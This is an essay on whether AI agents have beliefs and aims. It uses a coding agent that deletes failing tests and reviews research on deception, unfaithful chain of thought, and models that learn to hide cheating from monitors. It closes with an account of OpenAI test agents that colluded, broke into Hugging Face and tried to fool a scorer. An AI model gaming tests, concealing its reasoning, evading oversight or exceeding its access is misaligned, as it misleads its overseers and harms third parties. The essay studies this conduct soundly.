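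Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Their verdict depends on whether a model's behaviour is stable enough that its goals best explain it. They suggest two ways of dealing with instability. The first is that each conversation may produce a new agent, so that one wants to write a poem and the next wants to win at chess. But an agent that wanted only to win at chess would be very like the program to which Davidson denied any desires. The second is that the model may always have the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it. This is worth testing, but the goal explains nothing if we can count any answer as an attempt to please.

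Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the stronger claim in *AI Wellbeing* that nearly every major theory of belief and desire implies that some agents built on language models have both. Their main example is a group of agents from 2023 that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written background and a file of its observations and plans, which it uses to decide what to do next. Smallville's developers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

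The argument that interpretationism credits such agents with beliefs and desires assumes that the right pattern of behaviour is enough, whatever is going on inside the agent. That assumption fits Dennett better than Davidson. The philosopher William Child distinguishes "pure" interpretationism, on which being interpretable is sufficient for having beliefs, from "supplemented" interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Davidson's 1990 papers place him in the second group, because he also requires a shared world and a history. He would ask how an agent that had encountered only descriptions of parties could want to hold a party.

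Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition. A marionette might move exactly like someone with beliefs and desires, but they suggest that it has no beliefs of its own because we explain each movement by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. Davidson has a similar worry about the programmer who supplies all the meaning. The agents in Smallville seem to meet this condition, since the researchers set the goal of the party but didn't decide whom the agent would speak to next.

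Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". If it is a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone else assumes she meant a cricket bat. So her intention helps to settle what "bat" means. They argue that all words need such intentions, because any string of letters could have meant something else. The intentions needn't be conscious, but they think models lack even this undemanding kind. On their view, we read meaning into a model's sentences as we might read it into an ant's trail in the sand.

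The argument therefore needs the premise that models don't have these intentions, and some of the support for that premise is out of date or mistaken. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat models as learning only from text, though many now learn from images too. They also say that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then repeatedly adjusts the numbers for each word to reflect the words around it, so "bat" can have different numbers after a sentence about caves and after one about cricket. This weakens the case that a model couldn't intend to talk about animals, though it doesn't prove that one does.

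Other philosophers reject the premise that meaning requires a specific intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that someone can talk about the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because she learned his name from people who used it for him. They think a model might inherit the meanings of words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor, so a speaker who borrows a name must at least intend to use it for what it already names. Davidson would agree that intention is needed, but he would look for it in how the machine's words depend on the world.

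Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing minds to language models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, we can reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and we mean it literally when we say that chatbots answer ours. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

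The argument depends on the premise that our ordinary descriptions of chatbots are literally true, or at least that we are entitled to assume so. But Anna might also say that the notice on the café door answered her question, and she wouldn't conclude that it believed anything. She has more reason to attribute beliefs to the chatbot, because she can ask it further questions and see whether its answers fit together. In that case, the coherence of its behaviour supports the attribution more than the way people talk does. And someone with independent grounds for thinking that chatbots have no intentions would conclude, from Cappelen and Dever's own link between answering and intending, that chatbots don't really answer questions.

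### What Dennett and Hornsby would ask

By Dennett's standard, a good coding agent is already "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", because we can predict its behaviour well from the intentional stance. When a test fails, we can predict that the agent will open the file named in the error message, which nobody could easily work out from the billions of numbers in the model. This standard requires no special history, so the copy of Anna from the swamp would have beliefs at once. But if slight changes of wording regularly made our predictions fail, we would have less reason to attribute any particular belief to the agent.

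Hornsby discusses word processors and wasps, so we have to extend her view to language models. Being able to predict an agent's behaviour isn't enough for her, since the agent must also see some point in what it does. We can argue with a coding agent to some extent. If we point out that a test is wrong, the agent may correct the test and leave the rest of the code alone. But it is much less clear that anything matters to it, or that it could be glad when the test passed. Hornsby would probably say that present agents act only as if they had reasons. If she is right, finding representations inside a model wouldn't settle whether it has reasons, because we would still have to ask whether those representations belonged to an agent.

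### From reasons to moral status

On Davidson's account, an agent that has reasons has pro attitudes. To conclude that anything is good or bad for the agent, or that we ought to take its interests into account, we need a further premise about wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, according to a popular theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If that theory is true and some agents have desires of the relevant kind, those agents can be better or worse off.

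Not every pro attitude seems relevant to wellbeing, though. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined having a strange disposition to turn on any radio he saw. Davidson's broad notion of a pro attitude would probably cover this disposition, and it might explain why Quinn turned on a radio, but it is hard to believe he would be worse off if someone stopped him. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being merely disposed to bring something about from finding it appealing, and argues that only desires of the second kind contribute to wellbeing. A coding agent could have the first kind of desire without the second.

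Many philosophers also think that only conscious beings have wellbeing, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree. They imagine something that behaves just like a human being but has no experiences, and then give it one unchanging experience of a plain white field. The experience seems to make no difference to how well its life is going, so they doubt that consciousness could be what makes its satisfied desires count towards its wellbeing. But the example may show only that this experience is worthless. Someone who thinks that wellbeing depends on enjoyment and suffering would expect a white field to add nothing.

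Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that our desires can be satisfied while we are asleep, and that we may naturally say our lives improved overnight. Their opponents can reply that a sleeping person is still capable of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to prove that any machine has wellbeing, and they recommend great caution in how we treat such systems because we may never be certain whether they have it. Having reasons may not be necessary for moral status. A newborn baby has none of the connected beliefs and desires that Davidson requires, but it would still be wrong to hurt her.

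## Attributing beliefs and aims to a working AI system

Anna is a software developer who uses a coding agent to repair her programs. Each program comes with tests, which are short checks that it does what it should, and the agent can see the percentage that pass. Anna finds that the agent has raised this score by deleting the tests that failed. What she should do depends on why the agent deleted them. If it misread her instruction, she can write a clearer one. If it was aiming at a high score, she should expect it to find other ways of getting one.

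Anna can look into this without first deciding whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, count a system as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief, which is Dennett's standard. Someone who agrees with Hornsby can take every such attribution in an "as if" sense and will still want to know which ones predict what the agent does.

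Suppose Anna runs the agent 300 times on copies of the same program. These numbers are invented:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deletes failing tests |
|---|---|
| Deleting tests raises the score | 62 of 100 |
| Deleting tests doesn't raise the score | 4 of 100 |
| Deleting tests raises the score, but Anna has clarified that the tests must stay | 58 of 100 |

### Whose aim it is

The same trained model produced all 300 runs, but in 38 of the first 100 it left the tests alone, so it would be too simple to say that the model wants a high score. Perhaps the model often produces runs that aim at the score, or perhaps the aim belongs to a role the model is playing. We didn't have to ask whose aim explained Anna's walk, because Anna both wanted the coffee and went to get it.

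Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that role play undermines many tests of whether models deceive people. In one scenario, from a benchmark called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that only the guard knows about, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But its answer also described the guard snapping to attention and the calm look on his face, which suggests that the model was playing a part, as an actor does, rather than trying to deceive the user.

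To find out whether models take such scenarios seriously, the researchers asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter these prompts in real use. All but one rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the author of a prompt probably had, it often guessed "AI safety researcher" for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. The researchers admit that the first question may have suggested to the models that the scenarios were fake, so they also asked the second.

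A model can also seem to believe an identity it has been given, rather than just act it out. After a MASK scenario, the researchers could nearly always get Gemini to identify itself correctly by telling it to stop role-playing. But when they told it at the outset that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, and if so, it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. This is also the charitable interpretation, because Gemini had little to set against what the prompt said, whereas Anna could check a claim that she was her neighbour against a lifetime of memories.

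Anna should therefore look at what else her agent has read. If its instructions describe a ruthless engineer who always gets top marks, she can run the agent again without that description, and then with others. If the agent deletes tests about as often under several descriptions, she has some reason to attribute the tendency to the model. If it deletes them only as the ruthless engineer, it may just be playing the part she gave it.

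### Choices in many settings

Beliefs, desires and actions form what Smith and colleagues call an "intentional triad". If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. Saying that a model wants to reduce its errors in training doesn't help much. One could equally say that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, but animals don't think about that.

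Two further difficulties arise in attributing beliefs to a model. Its beliefs seem to change with its prompt far more than a person's or an animal's beliefs change with their surroundings. And if a system only talks, we can't compare its words with its actions, as we can when a human liar acts on something he denied. Anna can make this comparison because her agent also acts. If it reports that it has repaired the program, but has deleted the test that would have shown otherwise, she can weigh the deletion against the report.

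She still needs to see it choose in different settings. An agent that aimed at the score should sometimes use other easy ways of raising it, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program. It should leave the tests alone when they already pass. It should also behave much the same when she rewords the task or gives it a program in another language. If it deletes tests with only one program and one wording of the task, the explanation "It wants a high score" predicts very little.

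Researchers have tested the coherence of models' preferences on a much larger scale. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took a list of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Unlike Ramsey, who looked for exact indifference, they allowed for some inconsistency from the start. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and then predicts how often a model will choose *x* over *y*:

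P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the difference between the values into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. If the two are worth the same, it should choose *x* half the time.

The more capable the model, the better such values fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan.

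Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this result in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues had made the model pick one option or the other. When the critics also let GPT-4o treat the lives as equal, it mostly did so. Someone forced to choose between two identical tins of soup may always take the left one, and we could build a very consistent ranking from such choices without learning anything about what she values. Coherence alone therefore can't show that we have found a model's preferences, although incoherence would be evidence against this. The models were also only answering questions about outcomes. A model could consistently answer that it would prefer to leave tests in place, yet still delete them.

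### Misreading, habit or aim

Anna's figures help to separate three explanations of the deletions. Suppose her original instruction was "Make sure that all the tests pass". The agent may have taken this to mean that she wanted a perfect score and didn't mind how it got one. It would then delete tests only when this raised the score. An agent that was aiming at the score regardless of what she wanted would do the same. Only the third condition can distinguish these two explanations, because an agent that had merely misread her should stop once she made herself clear.

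The deletions fell only from 62 to 58. To see how much of that could be chance, we can work out the standard error of the difference:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.07

The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the four-point fall. The clarification may therefore have prevented as many as 18 deletions in every 100 runs, or none. Misreading could account for some of the original 62, but probably not most of them. Anna would need about 740 runs in each condition to estimate the effect to within five points. She should also check that the agent took in the new sentence, for instance by asking it to list what it mustn't do.

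Such misreadings do occur. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. The designers counted a wrong letter as deception. But Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plans. Anyone trying to deceive him would not have revealed that aim. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a single letter.

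The third explanation is habit. During training, the agent may have learned to delete whatever fails without looking at what it is deleting. This habit would produce about as many deletions in the second condition as in the first, but Anna found 4 in the second and 62 in the first. Even allowing for chance, the gap is at least 48 points.

A more specific habit would fit the figures better. If Anna set up the second condition by hiding the score, she also removed a possible trigger for the deletions. An agent that had learned to delete failing tests whenever it saw a score could then have produced all three results without considering how deletion would affect the score.

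Smith and colleagues make the same distinction with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help us tell which. They find a similar uncertainty in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get round the monitor, but Smith and colleagues guess that it had only acquired a reflex, because the task was so narrow.

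### Changing what the agent believes

Anna can test for the more specific habit by leaving the score visible and counting every deleted test as a failure. If the agent still deletes tests in about 60 runs out of 100, seeing the score probably triggers the deletions. If it deletes them in only a few runs, the deletions depend on how they affect the score.

A researcher can separate the actual effect of deleting tests from what an AI agent believes about it. In half of the runs, she falsely tells the agent that deleted tests count as failures. In the other half, she truthfully tells it that they don't. A reason explanation predicts that the agent will act on what she has told it, whether or not it is true. If the false warning stops most of the deletions, we can explain the deletions that occur without it by the agent's belief that deleting a test will raise the score.

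A stronger way to change a belief is to train the model on many documents that describe an invented fact as true. Smith and colleagues report that this works for some facts and fails for others, especially implausible ones. Researchers still have to interpret the model afterwards, using the same methods as for any other belief, to check whether it really treats the fact as true.

Even if all these experiments come out as the aim explanation predicts, Anna won't know why the score matters to the agent. It may want the score itself or her approval, or it may just be trying to reach the end of the task. James's wish to please his mother by going to church left the same kind of question open. Anna could tell the agent that she will read every change before she looks at the score. It should then delete far fewer tests if it wants her approval. The warning should make less difference if it wants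 the score, unless it expects her to put the tests back.

### What the agent writes about its reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If Anna's agent writes "Deleting these will get the score up" and then deletes the tests, that sentence is an obvious candidate for its reason. But people can sincerely explain choices they never made, and a model's account of itself could be wrong too.

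Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that the models could exploit to earn rewards. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers.

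So if Anna's agent deletes tests without mentioning the score, the omission is only weak evidence that the score didn't influence the deletion. An open admission is better evidence. Smith and colleagues think that when a model plainly writes that it intends to deceive someone, we can usually classify the case with little doubt. They add that present models are much less capable without written reasoning, and that the most sophisticated deception they know of in these models still relies on it.

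They don't think this will last. Future models may reason without words, or write in a way that hides what they are doing. Researchers who rely entirely on written reasoning will also count every deception the model doesn't write down as honest, and they won't be able to tell whether a detector is responding to the deception or just to the words about it.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, a model cheated on coding tasks and often wrote that it was going to. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without writing about it. If Anna's agent never mentions the score, she will want to know whether anyone trained it not to.

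She can also test whether a sentence in the agent's written reasoning affects what it does. She could stop the agent after it writes that deleting the tests will raise the score, change the sentence to say that it won't, and let the agent continue. If it deletes the tests just as often, the sentence probably didn't cause the deletion. This is the same kind of experiment as giving the agent a false warning.

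### Reading attitudes off the inside

Researchers can examine every number in a model as it runs, which nobody can do with Anna's brain. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed using this access to find out what a system believes and wants, a project he called "propositional interpretability". As The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains, we want to know whether a model believes that a war is happening or is itself trying to start one, not just that it has activated the concept of war.

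Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For Anna's agent, part of a log might read:

- Goal: the score goes up.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): if I delete this test, the score will go up.
- Goal: I delete this test.
- Action: I delete this test.

No log could be complete, since a system might have infinitely many attitudes, but Chalmers thinks a partial log of the most important ones is feasible. He would also like logs to record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms that produced it.

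Chalmers takes the idea from Davidson's radical interpreter by way of the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the interpreter much more evidence. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, such as the strengths of a network's connections, its activity and how its outputs depend on its inputs.

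To attribute attitudes on the basis of these facts, we need to know what gives an internal state its content. The Decoder describes two principles that Chalmers relies on. The first is that a state represents something if it reliably occurs with that thing in the world. The second is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. For instance, a state might represent cats if it regularly leads the system to use the word "cat".

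Davidson would say that a system can represent something without believing it. By the first principle, an entry in his flight computer's list might well represent a flight, though he denied that the computer knew anything about it. The gap between representing and believing is wider in a language model, because it may represent that the café is open when Anna has only said so, or when it is a line in a story. To tell whether the model believes it, we have to see what else the model does with it, such as whether it advises Anna to go there and whether it withdraws the advice when someone mentions a notice on the door. Davidson's interpreter would ask these questions, so a log of beliefs will depend on interpreting the whole system.

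Chalmers can accept much of this, because his method uses behaviour as well as internal states. He and Davidson disagree more about what counts as belief. Chalmers allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", which play the role of beliefs and desires without consciousness, and on his view even a thermostat has something like them. Davidson's conditions for belief are much stricter. The same log could therefore be accurate on Chalmers's view even if, on Davidson's, the system it describes believed nothing.

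Existing methods are still far from producing such a log. One alters parts of a network to find where it stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and can make the model place the tower in Rome. Another trains a simple classifier, or "probe", to read a particular fact from the network's activity, as researchers did for the state of each square on an Othello board. Both mostly detect states that resemble beliefs. A third method found more than 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but these mostly represent concepts rather than whole thoughts.

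These methods would help Anna less than she might hope, because her question is about a goal. A probe might show that the agent represents the effect of deletion on the score. If researchers altered that state and the deletions stopped, this would support the same explanation as her false warning did. But the agent could still have the aim of getting a high score even if they found no state that stood for wanting one. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may regularly use a certain kind of attack, and its opponent may do well to expect it, although nothing inside the program stands for that kind of attack. The program finds each move separately by searching through the possibilities.

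### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

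Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have just handed in their flags, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had got them. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check this too.

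This false belief is central to Wijk and colleagues' explanation. The agents wanted to pass and thought that a flag alone wouldn't be enough, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. The explanation has the form of Davidson's primary reason, and like his example of the trodden toes, it works even though the belief was false. It also explains why the agents went to so much trouble when they already had the flags, which a search for answers would not explain. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, according to OpenAI, the effort didn't improve their scores. That doesn't count against the explanation, which depends on what the agents expected to gain.

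The main evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. Their records showed that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared resources or passwords more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several of these motives. The investigators judged the main motive to be the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. They warn that these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records because of what they revealed about the scorer.

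The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

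The written reasoning may be more reliable here than in some other cases. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes it less likely that they were writing for show, though they may not have written down everything that moved them.

One agent's behaviour came close to a natural experiment. It had been coordinating much of the work on the scorer, and it asked others to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software that the agents had to break into. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if it had joined because it thought there might be one. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

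Their willingness to help one another is harder to explain. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One that had plenty of time left agreed to end its run early, and wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent might have cared about the others, but another wrote "We should obey collective", which sounds more like following orders. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so a learned habit could partly explain their behaviour. When an agent writes "we", it is also unclear whether to attribute aims to a single run or to the whole group.

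Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for going on as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent concluded that it should continue, so in Davidson's terms it didn't show weakness of will. At least one agent reached the opposite conclusion and refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of some private data, asked the other agents for their consent, and apparently dropped the idea when one of them objected on ethical grounds. Ethical considerations sometimes affected what the agents did, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was rare.

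OpenAI's own report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. A reader's comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's personal account, likewise suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. These explanations are simpler, but they blur the difference between solving a task and getting a passing result. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, and they wanted to look as though they had succeeded. Anna would face the same ambiguity if she said that her agent was only trying to make the tests pass.

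Nobody has yet been able to test the explanation by experiment. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated afterwards. The investigators couldn't question it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The agreed scope of the investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, a reader blames OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and study their training data.

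With that access, they could repeat the test in a secure copy of the original environment and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer would check only the flag. If Wijk and colleagues are right, most of those agents should hand in their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. If they attacked it as often as the other half did, we would have to explain the attacks by some other reason, or by a habit that the agents followed without a reason.
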